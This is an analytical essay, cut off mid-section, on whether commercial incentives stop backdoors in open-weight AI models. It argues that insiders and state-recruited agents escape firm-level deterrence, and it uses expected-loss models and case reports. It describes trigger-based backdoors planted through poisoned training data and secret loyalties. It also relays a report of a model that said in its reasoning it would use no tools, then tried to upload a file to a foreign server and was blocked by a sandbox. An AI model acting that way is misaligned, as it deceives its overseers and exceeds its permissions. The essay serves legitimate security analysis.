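# Insiders and infiltrated agents as a gap in the commercial deterrence of AI model backdoors

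## Open-weight models, backdoors and the argument from commercial interest

A backdoor in an artificial intelligence (AI) model is behaviour that somebody has deliberately planted and that stays hidden until a chosen condition occurs. The worry is greatest for open-weight models, which companies release for anyone to download. One counterargument is that a company has a strong commercial reason not to release a model with a backdoor, because it would lose its customers and reputation if anyone found out. Deterrence that works through losses to the company as a whole is firm-level deterrence. It leaves a gap because the penalty falls on the company, but a single employee, a contractor or an intelligence service might plant the backdoor without management knowing. Most of the public argument concerns Chinese models, since China's leading developers release open-weight models far more often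 than their American rivals do, but the reasoning applies to developers in any country.

### Weights, and how training produces them

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run, usually without the data used to train it. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, which Ding and Anderson describe in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* as "the internal settings that shape how a model responds". A fully open-source model also comes with its code and training data. The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* makes the same distinction. The Chinese models at the centre of the debate, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, are not fully open source, because their developers all withhold the training data, according to a Nikkei Asia article of August 2026 that KrASIA republished.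 Companies also decide release by release whether to publish the weights. Alibaba has opened more than 460 models, but Ding and Anderson report that it unveiled the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without the weights.

An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the model's weights during training. In pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of general text, much of it from the public web, and the model predicts each next fragment. After every batch, the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to bring the predictions closer to the real text. Post-training consists of later, smaller stages that shape the model's behavior. The developer uses sample answers, ratings of answers and, for models that will operate computers, simulated tasks with a reward for finishing them. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights,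 known as checkpoints, and eventually publishes one of them.

All these stages adjust the same weights, and the published file does not record which examples changed which weights. This allows data poisoning, in which someone plants examples in the training data so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not intend.

### What a backdoor would look like

Suppose a company releases a coding model that writes sound software for every customer except one. When a request or an attached file contains the name of Halden Rail, a fictional train operator, the model leaves out the check that stops one passenger from opening another passenger's account. The planted omission is the backdoor, and the customer's name is the trigger that activates it. A date or a type of situation could also be a trigger. Whoever plants the backdoor doesn't need access to Halden Rail's computers. In principle,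 they only need to slip in training examples where code for Halden Rail lacks the check and similar code for other customers has it.

A secret loyalty is a planted disposition to covertly serve a particular person or organisation, with or without a fixed trigger. Open censorship is different because, although it may be deliberate, anyone can observe it by asking the relevant question. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that told researchers there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps in China. Halden Rail's engineers, by contrast, would have no reason to suspect that their competitors were getting better code.

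Having a model's weights is not enough to rule out a backdoor. In ordinary software, a backdoor triggered by a customer's name would need a line of code that checks for that name, and someone reading the source code could find it. A model has no such line. Its owner can run it and study the output, but this only covers the requests the owner thought to try. If the trigger were any ordered pair of words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 2.5 billion candidates, and the tester would still have to ask for the right sort of program and notice what was missing from it. A tester who already suspected customer names would have a much shorter list. In *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, the software developer Willison (2025) argues that the root of the problem is the closed training data, without which nobody can conclusively rule out that an open-weight model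 adds backdoors to the code it generates.

Closed models, which customers reach only through the developer's servers, are no easier to check. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong quoted in KrASIA's article, points out that outsiders can see neither their training data nor whether they contain a backdoor. Open weights do add one complication, because other companies build on them. When Rakuten launched Japan's largest model in March 2026, its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. A backdoor in the original model might carry over to models built on it, whose users may not know where the weights came from.

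### The argument from commercial interest

People who defend the use of Chinese open-weight models often argue instead that the user controls the machine. Kyle Miller of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Nikkei Asia that a self-hosted model sending data to Beijing "simply cannot happen". The China technology specialist Samm Sacks, in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, likewise emphasizes who owns and operates the server. This argument addresses spying but not the Halden Rail case, where no data goes back to the developer and the customer installs the faulty program on its own servers.

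The commercial argument would cover that case. The version below is a reconstruction, and no particular author should be held to its wording:

1. If a company plants a backdoor in a model that it releases, outsiders are likely enough to discover it.
2. Discovery would be ruinous for the company.
3. The company knows this.
4. So the company will not plant a backdoor.

Let *B* be the backdoor's value to the company, *L* the company's loss if the backdoor is discovered, and *p* the probability of discovery. Discovery is "likely enough" to deter the company when *p* × *L* exceeds *B*. If the loss would be a thousand times the benefit, a chance of discovery above one in a thousand is enough. The argument can therefore hold even if testing is poor, provided the loss is large enough. But it also rests on the unstated assumption that whoever plants the backdoor weighs the company's benefit and loss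 as their own.

The losses could be large. According to KrASIA's article, DeepSeek accounts for 27% of use on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, and Alibaba's models have been downloaded more than three billion times. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, lists Western products built on Chinese models, including the software company Cursor's coding model and Airbnb's customer service. The weights are free to download, so the damage would be to the developer's paid services and its reputation among the businesses that build on its work.

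Some of that damage has already happened without a proven backdoor. Nathan Lambert, who works on the rival OLMo models, wrote in 2025 that people underestimate how many companies "cannot use Qwen and DeepSeek open models because they come from China". The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies in October 2026 to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. These losses slightly weaken the second premise, because proof of a backdoor cannot drive away customers who have already left on suspicion, and those customers include some that a Chinese intelligence service would most like to reach. The premise mostly holds, though, since the download figures show that many customers remain.

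### Five ways a backdoor could arise

The conclusion is about "the company", and a company's model can end up with a backdoor in at least five ways. The Halden Rail case can illustrate all of them.

| Origin | How it might happen to Halden Rail | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Management chooses it | Executives want a hold over the operator and tell engineers to add the examples | The people who answer for the company's losses |
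| A state compels management | An intelligence service orders the executives to do it | The state, with management able to resist or comply |
| An insider acts alone | An engineer with a grudge against the operator edits the post-training data | One employee or contractor |
| An infiltrated agent acts for a state | An engineer makes the same edit on instructions from an intelligence service | The service and its agent |
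| An outsider poisons public data | Somebody posts faulty code that mentions the operator where the developer will collect it | A stranger to the company |

The argument from commercial interest applies directly only to the first row, where the people weighing the benefit of a backdoor would also have to explain the loss.

If a state tries to compel a company to plant a backdoor, executives must weigh losing customers against whatever the state can do to them if they refuse, which depends partly on the country's intelligence laws. The state may have its own reasons for restraint. Homeland Security Newswire's article describes China's stock of open-weight models as an asset that Beijing can now spread abroad through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July 2026. A backdoor scandal would damage that effort. An associate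 at an international law firm, speaking anonymously to Nikkei Asia, drew the opposite lesson, that China could later weaponize foreign reliance on these models. Beijing could protect the models' reputation at one time and exploit that reliance at another.

An insider is an employee or contractor with authorised access to a developer's data, code or weights. To plant a backdoor, the insider needs write access, which is permission to change these and not just read them. If the company were ruined, the insider might lose a job and some shares, but this is less than the company would lose, and an insider with a grudge may not mind the ruin at all. An infiltrated agent is an insider who works covertly for an outside body, such as an intelligence service, that either placed them in the company or recruited them later. If the agent works for a rival country, the company's collapse could count as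 a second success. Fear of commercial loss can deter insiders and agents only indirectly, by leading the company to monitor its staff, which may catch or discourage them. Whether this happens is a separate factual question that none of the argument's three premises addresses.

The argument from commercial interest doesn't cover outsiders either, except to the extent that the company cleans its training data. Outsiders' text does get into that data. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune on a peer-reviewed study in Nature, which found evidence that Chinese state-controlled media enters AI training data and can influence how models answer questions about China. Researchers also found that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. This is influence rather than a backdoor, since there is no sign of a hidden trigger, but it reached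 models whose developers did not want it.

### The public record

US officials name backdoors among their grounds for restricting Chinese models. Viola Zhou reported in Rest of World on 4 August 2026 that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to the summary in Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026). The Hoover Institution (2026) lists her article as *Why Silicon Valley is divided over China's powerful, cheap AI models*. Jason Corso, a professor of AI at the University of Michigan, told Nikkei Asia that month that a backdoor was "theoretically possible" but that he knew of no documented instance. He added that current models struggle to retain conditional triggers reliably, a claim to which the poisoning experiments are relevant.

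Several tests have produced results that at first sight resemble Halden Rail. In the earliest, in May 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese coding models and one American one, changing who the user appeared to be. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code* reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user seemed to work for the US government. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced about 130% more vulnerabilities for that user than for a neutral one. The American model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote more secure code for the government user, though Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had the lowest vulnerability score of all five, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026). Booz Allen said the evidence did not show backdoors or deliberate insertion. Lukasz Olejnik, a senior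 research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that the report did not fully support its stronger claims. He thought that unnatural prompts, such as telling the model that the user worked for the FBI, might have changed the output.

In October the security company Hirundo published a narrower comparison on Qwen3-Coder. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026) that 70% of the applications written for a US defence contractor had vulnerabilities, against 59% for a Chinese one. Hirundo's headline figure of "19% more likely" is the ratio of these rates (70/59 ≈ 1.19). Luria, writing for Hirundo, adds that asking for secure code did not help, and that the US contractor's applications were then 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's. Hirundo, which sells this kind of repair, says it closed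 the gaps by altering the weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party.

If the result holds up, the customer's identity changes the quality of the code, which should worry a US defence contractor whatever the cause. But this behaviour falls short of a backdoor. A model that writes vulnerable applications for 59% of its Chinese customers' requests is mostly just bad at writing secure code, and the American label only raises that rate. Associations in the training data could have this effect without anyone intending it. The repair is consistent with either explanation, because the weights would store both an accidental habit and a planted one.

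The Canadian developer Cohere reported on 26 October that another Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. Cohere had asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, and the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools before attempting the upload. Cohere's sandbox, a sealed test environment, blocked the attempt. The behaviour appeared in fewer than one action in 100,000, but IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* relays Cohere's estimate that a service handling ten million actions a week could see as many as 100 attempts. The assurance that a self-hosted model cannot send data back to its developer therefore needs qualifying when the model can run commands on an internet-connected machine.

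Outside researchers mostly suspected an accident of training. If Alibaba's simulated tasks routinely stored files on Alibaba's own servers, the model would learn to store files there. UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China* reports that one sceptic who went through Cohere's logs accepted that the model invents suspicious web addresses but found no confirmation of a backdoor. Cohere sells models to governments and could gain from distrust of free Chinese ones, though it published its logs when developers asked for more evidence.

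Zhou's statement therefore still appears to stand, but it covers only what people have published. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that neither China nor the United States has a general rule requiring companies to tell the public about serious AI security incidents. He also says that the Chinese developer Z.ai took down its public list of software vulnerabilities that its model had found, and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. A developer that discovered a backdoor in its own model might well fix it and say nothing, partly for fear of commercial ruin.

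Even a well-documented trigger might not show which row of the table it belongs in. According to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026), Cohere wrote that its finding could be a harmless remnant of training or a deliberate mechanism for calling home, and that nobody outside the lab that trained the model could say which. If one engineer had caused it by editing a training task, the lab might not know either.

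## The view that a company with much to lose will police its own staff

An engineer with a grudge can plant a backdoor without sharing the company's losses. Someone who still trusts the company can reply that its executives know this and, with billions at stake, will spend money to stop the engineer. The company will vet applicants, limit write access, have a second person review changes, and dismiss and report anyone it catches. Its fear of ruin would then protect users from its staff as well as its management.

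This reasoning is most developed in law and economics, where scholars have long asked why a court should penalise a company for what an employee did.

### How a penalty on the company reaches its staff

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. Kraakman's *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998) surveys the economic case for this rule. Employers and employees can agree between themselves who will bear a loss, so it isn't obvious why it should matter which of them the law holds liable. Lewis Kornhauser and Alan Sykes answered in the early 1980s that it matters mainly because employees can't pay. They used principal-agent models, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ from its own and whom it can control only with effort or expense. If faulty code costs Halden Rail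 $200m, suing the engineer who planted the backdoor would recover perhaps a house and some savings. Making the developer pay gives it a reason to check who can edit its training data.

Kornhauser also pointed out that an outsider may find it extremely costly to work out which of a company's many employees caused the harm. This applies well to AI models because the weights don't record who supplied which training example, though the developer may have logs that do.

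Arlen and Kraakman (1997) argue in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that penalising a corporation can change what its people do, even though, as they write, "Corporations don't misbehave, people do". The company can punish staff itself, often more cheaply than the state could. It can make misconduct harder, for example by screening new employees, tightening security at a pharmaceutical warehouse or requiring several managers to take part in setting prices. It can also make wrongdoers easier to catch, for example by recording brokers' calls at a securities firm. An AI developer might run background checks, require a second engineer to approve every change to the training data, and log who changed what.

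Companies can also use pay to deter misconduct. A wage above the market rate gives staff more to lose if they are dismissed, though Arlen and Kraakman warn that it won't deter people who expect to lose their jobs anyway. Shares give an engineer something to lose in a scandal, and give innocent colleagues a reason to report what they see. Prosecution is a heavier threat. Kraakman describes an argument by A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell that employers often cannot punish staff severely enough on their own, so the state may need to fine or imprison the individual too. The company would then help by catching the culprit and handing over the evidence. How much these measures deter a person with a grudge or a foreign handler depends on that person's motives.

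Most of this theory concerns fines and damages, whereas the commercial argument concerns lost customers, which makes the commercial argument stronger in one respect. In the United States, a company is generally liable for an employee's crime only if the employee meant to benefit the company, and an infiltrated agent trying to ruin it would not meet that condition. According to a ProMarket article on recent work by Arlen and Kornhauser, many legal systems outside US federal law limit a company's liability to the conduct of its board or senior management. Customers can leave without asking who planted the backdoor or whether the executives knew. Arlen and Kraakman therefore treat market penalties as a form of strict liability, meaning the company bears the loss however careful it was.

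### What the company would spend

How much the company spends on controls depends on what it expects to save. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, models somebody who can reduce the chance of an accident by taking more care, and defines the best level of care as the one that minimises the cost of care plus the expected loss. For insider backdoors, the company would choose its yearly spending on controls, *c*, to minimise

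*c* + *p*(*c*) × *d* × *L*

Here *p*(*c*) is the yearly chance that an insider plants a backdoor that reaches a released model, and it falls as spending rises. The chance that somebody finds the backdoor and traces it to the company's model is *d*, and the company's loss if that happens is *L*. (The earlier inequality for a backdoor planted by management used *p* for the chance of discovery, which is now part of *d*.)

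Suppose, for illustration, that controls costing $20m a year cut *p* from 0.5% to 0.05% and that *L* is $10bn. Nobody has measured these figures.

| | If *d* is 0.1 | If *d* is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss without controls | $5m | $45m |
| Expected yearly loss with controls | $0.5m | $4.5m |
| Expected saving | $4.5m | $40.5m |
| Cost of controls | $20m | $20m |
| Does the company buy them? | No | Yes |

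In both columns, the controls stop nine in ten insider backdoors. But a company that expects nobody to find a backdoor has little reason to pay for the controls. With these numbers, it buys them only if *d* exceeds about 0.44. If *d* stayed at 0.1, the possible loss would have to exceed $44bn.

This test is much harder to meet than the one for management, where a discovery chance of just over one in a thousand was enough if the loss was a thousand times the benefit. Executives who plant a backdoor know that it exists, whereas the chance of an insider backdoor is only one in 200 a year. The company therefore discounts the loss both for the chance that there is no backdoor and for the chance that nobody finds it. The possible loss could be more than enough to deter a company from planting a backdoor, yet too small to make guarding against its own engineers seem worthwhile.

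Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, reach a compatible conclusion by comparing tampering with service outages. They think AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to keep their services running, because an outage directly reduces revenue. In the formula, *d* is close to 1 for an outage because customers notice it at once. Companies also have reputational reasons to prevent tampering, but Banerjee and Aarne judge that market incentives alone are unlikely to lead them to fund the research and engineering this requires. They do not measure what companies spend.

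The example may be unfair to the view in two ways. First, companies also buy access limits and logs to stop rivals from stealing their weights. If the company would spend $15m of the $20m on preventing theft anyway, the extra protection against backdoors costs only $5m, and the company buys it once *d* exceeds about 11%. But the overlap is probably smaller than that, because preventing theft mostly means limiting who can read or copy the weights, whereas inserting a backdoor requires write access.

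The other uncertainty is *p*. If executives put the yearly chance of an insider backdoor at 5%, and the controls still stopped nine in ten, the saving would be $45m even with *d* at 0.1, and they would buy the controls. But they have very little data for estimating *p*, and a company that has never found a backdoor could easily conclude that the risk is negligible.

### Harm that the company does not pay for

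The formula counts only the company's losses. Suppose an insider backdoor would do $50bn of damage to Halden Rail and all the other users of the model. The same $20m of controls would then prevent an expected $225m of damage a year. The users suffer whether or not anyone traces the damage to the model, so *d* doesn't reduce their loss. With *d* at 0.1, the company still expects to save only $4.5m a year, so it declines to spend the $20m.

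A large enough penalty could in theory close this gap. Arlen and Kraakman give the usual rule, which sets the penalty at the harm divided by the probability of detection. A company with a one-in-ten chance of detection would have to face a penalty of ten times the harm, or $500bn in this case. Lost business could be that large, but there is no reason to expect it, especially when many of the users downloaded the model for free and were never customers.

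A developer also couldn't pay such a sum unless it was worth that much. Shavell calls a party "judgment proof" when it owns less than it might owe. In his example, a person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. He proves that under strict liability such a party takes no care if its assets are low enough, and takes more care as its assets rise past that point. Reputational losses are limited in the same way, since a company can't lose more business than it has.

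For a laboratory worth $1bn, *L* is therefore at most $1bn. Even if discovery were certain, the controls in the example would save the laboratory only $4.5m a year. It would have to be worth more than $4.4bn before buying them made financial sense. Arlen and Kraakman cite a study by Mark Cohen that found that 35.7% of organisations convicted of US federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm. Those organisations were mostly closely held firms and not technology companies, but being unable to pay for the harm is evidently a common problem.

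A small laboratory's controls may also cost less, because it has fewer staff and training runs to supervise. If adequate protection cost it $2m, the controls would be worth buying whenever *d* exceeded 44%, as for the larger company. But some costs don't fall with the number of staff. Checking a very large training set takes much the same work whether the laboratory employs 50 people or 5,000.

As remedies for limited assets, Shavell considers requiring a minimum level of assets, extending liability to a parent company that controls the laboratory, regulating safety directly, and threatening individuals with prison. He also considers compulsory liability insurance, which would make the company pay for expected harm through its premiums. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2004) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers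 can observe how careful the company is, and weakens them when insurers cannot. An insurer could probably check that a second engineer must approve changes to the training data, but it is harder to check whether that engineer reads them.

The formula also treats the company as a single decision-maker, although executives choose the spending. Arlen and Kraakman concede that managers of publicly held companies bear much of the cost of policing and don't directly bear the company's liability. An executive who expects to leave in two years may care little about a backdoor that surfaces in five. Buell, a law professor at Duke University, argues that managers' incentives matter even more, and are harder to get right, when the managers did not commit the wrong themselves. A manager who fails to stop an infiltrated agent is in that position.

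### When monitoring hurts the company

So far *d* has stayed fixed while the company chose its controls, but logs and investigations can also produce the evidence that ties a backdoor to the company. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) introduced the general problem that a company may avoid monitoring because what it finds can be used to penalise it.

Arlen and Kraakman illustrate this with a company where five employees commit a wrong if nobody monitors them. Each wrong has a one-in-five chance of detection, so the company expects to pay one penalty. With monitoring, only three employees commit the wrong, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the company expects to pay one and a half penalties plus the cost of monitoring. Monitoring reduces wrongdoing but leaves the company worse off, and a larger penalty makes it even less attractive.

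The backdoor example can turn out almost as badly. If the $20m of controls cut *p* from 0.5% to 0.05% as before, but also raise *d* from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected loss falls only from $5m to $4.5m. The company would spend $20m to save $500,000.

Monitoring before release largely avoids this perverse incentive. If a reviewer finds the poisoned examples while the model is still in training, the company can return to an earlier checkpoint before any customer receives the backdoor. It may lose some weeks of work, but not $10bn. The incentive is therefore strongest for investigations of models already in use, and a sensible company could check carefully before release but prefer not to look afterwards.

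Staff may expect that the company would rather not carry out its threats to monitor and report them. Once employees believe they are monitored, they are deterred whether or not anybody reads the logs, so the company can save money by not reading them. Arlen and Kraakman call this a credibility problem, because employees who understand the incentive may stop believing the threat. The problem is worse when the threat is to report somebody after the event. If the developer of Halden Rail's coding model found the planted examples a year after release, prosecuting the engineer would mean announcing the backdoor in court, so the developer might prefer to dismiss the engineer quietly. An insider who expects that has much less reason to fear prison, which was supposed to be the heaviest personal penalty.

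Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties on a whole firm can discourage monitoring. They write about professional firms, and their main example is the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after its conviction, so their result may not apply to an AI developer. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a company will always watch its staff more closely when a scandal would do it more damage.

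The usual reply is to reward companies that monitor and report. Under what Arlen and Kraakman call composite liability, every company pays something for an employee's wrong, but one that failed to monitor, investigate or report pays more. If a wrong in the five-employee company above did $100m of harm, the reduced fine would be $200m, because monitoring gives a one-in-two chance of detection, and the full fine would be at least $300m plus the cost of monitoring. If the government had an 80% chance of discovering a wrong that the company already knew about, staying silent would cost the company an expected $240m or more. Reporting would cost $200m, so the company would report. The threat to monitor also becomes credible, because failing to monitor now carries its own penalty. US sentencing guidelines have offered companies reductions of this sort since 1991, although Arlen and Kraakman thought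 in 1997 that they did too little to encourage monitoring and reporting.

A court can reduce the fine for a company that reports a backdoor, but it can't bring back lost customers. Suppose that reporting costs the company the full $10bn in lost business. If there is a 90% chance that outsiders would find the backdoor anyway, an extra penalty of about $1.1bn for concealment is enough to make reporting cheaper. If the chance is only 10%, the penalty has to exceed $90bn. Customers might think better of a company that confessed, but even if that halved the lost business, the penalty would still have to exceed $40bn. Rewards for self-reporting therefore work best where detection is already good, which is also where the company already had the most reason to buy controls.

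A government could penalise poor monitoring before anyone discovers a backdoor. Arlen and Kraakman suggest that where a company could not pay for the eventual harm, the government might inspect its monitoring in advance and fine it for shortcomings. The company's incentive to monitor would then depend on the chance that an inspector notices a missing control, which could be high even when the chance of finding a backdoor is low. The inspector would still need to know which controls work, and Shavell notes that the quality of safety regulation is limited by the regulator's ability to design it.

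## The view that penalties on the company do not restrain an insider

A company that could lose $10bn over a backdoor may log every edit and check every dataset. On this view, the potential loss doesn't deter an engineer from planting a backdoor, because the engineer wouldn't pay the $10bn.

Two works from 2026 support this view. Banerjee and Aarne count insiders among four kinds of attacker who might tamper with a model, along with states, terrorist organisations and AI systems that have developed goals of their own. They consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. They mention prosecution and civil claims as consequences for an insider who is caught, but not the company's lost customers. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a research note from January 2026, also names an AI company's employee as a possible attacker,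 alone or with a foreign power. Neither work gives a probability, and Forethought calls its note rough and expects such attacks to become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

### What each kind of insider would lose

An insider makes a different comparison from the company's, and goes ahead if

*b* > *d* × *h* × *L* + *i* × *J*

Here *b* is what the backdoor is worth to the insider, while *d* (the chance of discovery) and *L* (the company's loss) are as before, and *h* is the fraction of that loss that falls on the insider. The last term covers personal punishment, where *i* is the chance that somebody identifies the insider and *J* is the harm to the insider from dismissal, prison and anything else that follows.

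Suppose an engineer owns 0.01% of the company that develops Halden Rail's coding model. If *L* is $10bn and *d* is 0.1, the company's expected loss is $1bn, and the engineer's share is $100,000. Doubling the market penalty would cost the engineer only another $100,000. So for most staff, nearly all the restraint has to come from *i* × *J*.

How well this describes a real person depends on the motive. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces a popular list of spies' motives (money, ideology, coercion and ego) to Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. An engineer motivated by ideology might target Halden Rail because it carries weapons for an army that the engineer opposes. This engineer could lose the same job and shares as any colleague but values the cause more. Until someone finds the backdoor, the engineer wants the company to do well,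 because the plan depends on Halden Rail continuing to use the company's model. Discovery would end the plan, so the engineer has a reason to hide the backdoor carefully, but that risk is hardly a reason not to plant it.

An aggrieved employee may have less to lose. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders in US critical infrastructure between 1996 and 2002. Revenge was a motive in 84% of the cases, and a particular event, most often dismissal, triggered 92%. By the time of the sabotage, 59% of the insiders had already left the organisation, so their former employer could no longer threaten to sack them. Most did not make anything like the calculation above, since 85% had not considered how severe the consequences might be. A former employee would usually lack write access to training data, but could have planted the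 examples before leaving.

To offset the company's penalty, an intelligence service would need to pay the engineer more than $100,000 for the expected loss on the shares, plus something for the risk of prison. In practice, money often plays no part. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, studied 67 Americans who began committing espionage-related offences after 1989 and found that 68% received no payment. Money was a motive for 28% and divided loyalties for 22%.

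Coercion works by making refusal harmful to the target. *Why Spy Now?* (Wilder, 2017), an article in the CIA's journal, describes how unscrupulous intelligence services run up a target's gambling debts or arrange a compromising affair with a partner they control. They may also cause a crisis for a relative and offer spying as the way out. An engineer in this position would share the company's losses as much as any other employee, and might regret them, but the debt, affair or family crisis would be more urgent.

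Senior executives are the hardest case for this view because their *h* is large. A founder who owns 5% of the company would lose $500m of the $10bn, and with *d* at 0.1 would expect to lose $50m. Banerjee and Aarne still think executives deserve particular scrutiny. Executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the people who would review it, which lowers their chance of getting caught. They could also gain much more than any engineer. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a chief executive giving a very capable model a secret loyalty and using it to sway public debate or pursue private interests. They acknowledge that junior researchers have more direct access to the training data, so an executive might need an accomplice.

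Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents. These cases show that leaders with a lot to lose sometimes gamble on not being caught, but the deception at Enron and Volkswagen was meant to benefit the company, at least at first. They are therefore better evidence that market penalties can fail to deter management than that executives will betray their own firms.

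An executive can also reduce *h* by selling shares before the news comes out. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers tended to trade on undisclosed cyberattacks when state law let them decide whether to disclose, and did so less when the law clearly required them to report.

### When the insider wants the company to fail

Somebody who hates the company counts its loss as part of the reward. Suppose a disgruntled engineer would give up a dollar to make the company lose $5,000. With a 0.01% stake, the engineer's own share of that loss is only 50 cents. The market penalty was supposed to protect users, but every increase in *L* lets this engineer hurt the company more, which makes the backdoor more attractive.

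Leaving aside the engineer's risk of punishment, better detection has the same perverse effect. Unlike the ideologue, who needs the backdoor to stay hidden, this engineer needs somebody to find it and could anonymously send a journalist the trigger.

A foreign intelligence service might gain both from using a backdoor and from the commercial damage when it is discovered. Banerjee and Aarne begin their report with an imaginary attack in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence poisons an American coding model and uses the resulting flaws to break into banks and military systems. The American developer discovers the backdoor nine months later, and Chinese technology companies then gain market share abroad. If a service planted a backdoor in its own country's leading model, the scandal would instead help foreign competitors.

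Still, a backdoor is an odd choice for most people with a grudge. In 61% of the cases that Keeney and colleagues studied, the saboteur used fairly unsophisticated methods, and most victims noticed the sabotage because a system behaved strangely or stopped working. One administrator at a defence manufacturer planted code that deleted the only copy of the company's production software after he was dismissed. The damage exceeded $10m, and about 80 people lost their jobs. An AI engineer who wanted revenge could immediately delete checkpoints or leak confidential plans, while planting a backdoor and waiting for the scandal would take unusual patience.

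### Why the company might remove a backdoor quietly

As the earlier self-reporting example showed, a developer that would lose a lot of business by announcing an insider's backdoor has a reason to fix it quietly. Organisations often deal with insiders privately. PwC's *US cybercrime* (2014) describes a survey of more than 500 executives in American businesses, law enforcement and government agencies. According to Proofpoint, a security company, 75% of participants handled insider incidents internally, without going to court or the police. The Software Engineering Institute's *2016 U.S. State of Cybercrime Highlights* (2017) reports the same tendency among about 400 organisations.

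Fear of scandal explains only some of this. Keeney and colleagues list bad publicity as one reason for not reporting insiders, along with minor damage and a lack of evidence, and many incidents in the surveys were presumably too small to interest the police. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) offer more direct evidence about the commercial motive in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* They studied how the stock market responded to cyberattacks on American companies and concluded that the results were consistent with under-reporting.

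Silence does more harm with open weights than with a model that runs only on the developer's servers. The developer can replace its own copy overnight, but it can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded. Halden Rail will go on using the old model unless it happens to upgrade, and so will anyone who has built a product on it. A warning would let them all switch. The engineer, dismissed without explanation, can apply to another AI developer, whose background check will find nothing.

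### How much risk would remain

Even if the market penalty worked almost perfectly on management, insiders could leave a substantial risk. Let *n* be the number of people with write access, *a* the yearly chance that any one of them attempts to plant a backdoor, and *s* the share of attempts that the company stops. When the chances are small, the yearly risk that an insider's backdoor reaches a released model is roughly

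*n* × *a* × (1 − *s*)

Suppose that 100 people have write access, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance (*a*) of trying to plant a backdoor in a given year, and that the company stops half of all attempts. The insider risk is then about 0.5% a year. Suppose also that management would have a 1% yearly chance of deliberately planting a backdoor if it did not fear losing business, and that this fear cuts the chance to 0.1%. Deterrence then removes nine-tenths of the management risk, but the total risk falls only from about 1.5% to 0.6%, and insiders account for most of what is left.

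The result depends heavily on headcount and on how many attempts the company stops. The table keeps *a* at 1 in 10,000 and gives the yearly insider risk for one developer.

| People with write access | No attempts stopped | Half stopped | Nine in ten stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

If 20 people have write access and controls stop nine in ten attempts, insiders add little risk, and deterring management cuts the total risk of a backdoor from about 1% to 0.12%. If 500 people have write access and controls stop half of attempts, deterring management cuts the total only from 3.4% to 2.6%. A company can therefore greatly reduce the risk from insiders by restricting write access and reviewing changes. The $20m of controls in the earlier spending example would reduce a 0.5% risk to 0.05%, if the company thought them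 worth buying.

Users also rely on more than one developer. If each of ten developers had a 0.5% chance per year of releasing an insider's backdoor, the chance that at least one did so would be about 5% a year, or 22% over five years. Even with deterrence, management decisions at the same ten companies would add about 1% a year. The insider figures include backdoors that harm only one customer or never activate.

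### A state needs only one recruit

The calculation treats each attempt as an independent event. That may be reasonable for grudges, which mostly arise for private reasons. The assumption fails when an intelligence service is recruiting, because the service can respond to a refusal by approaching someone else.

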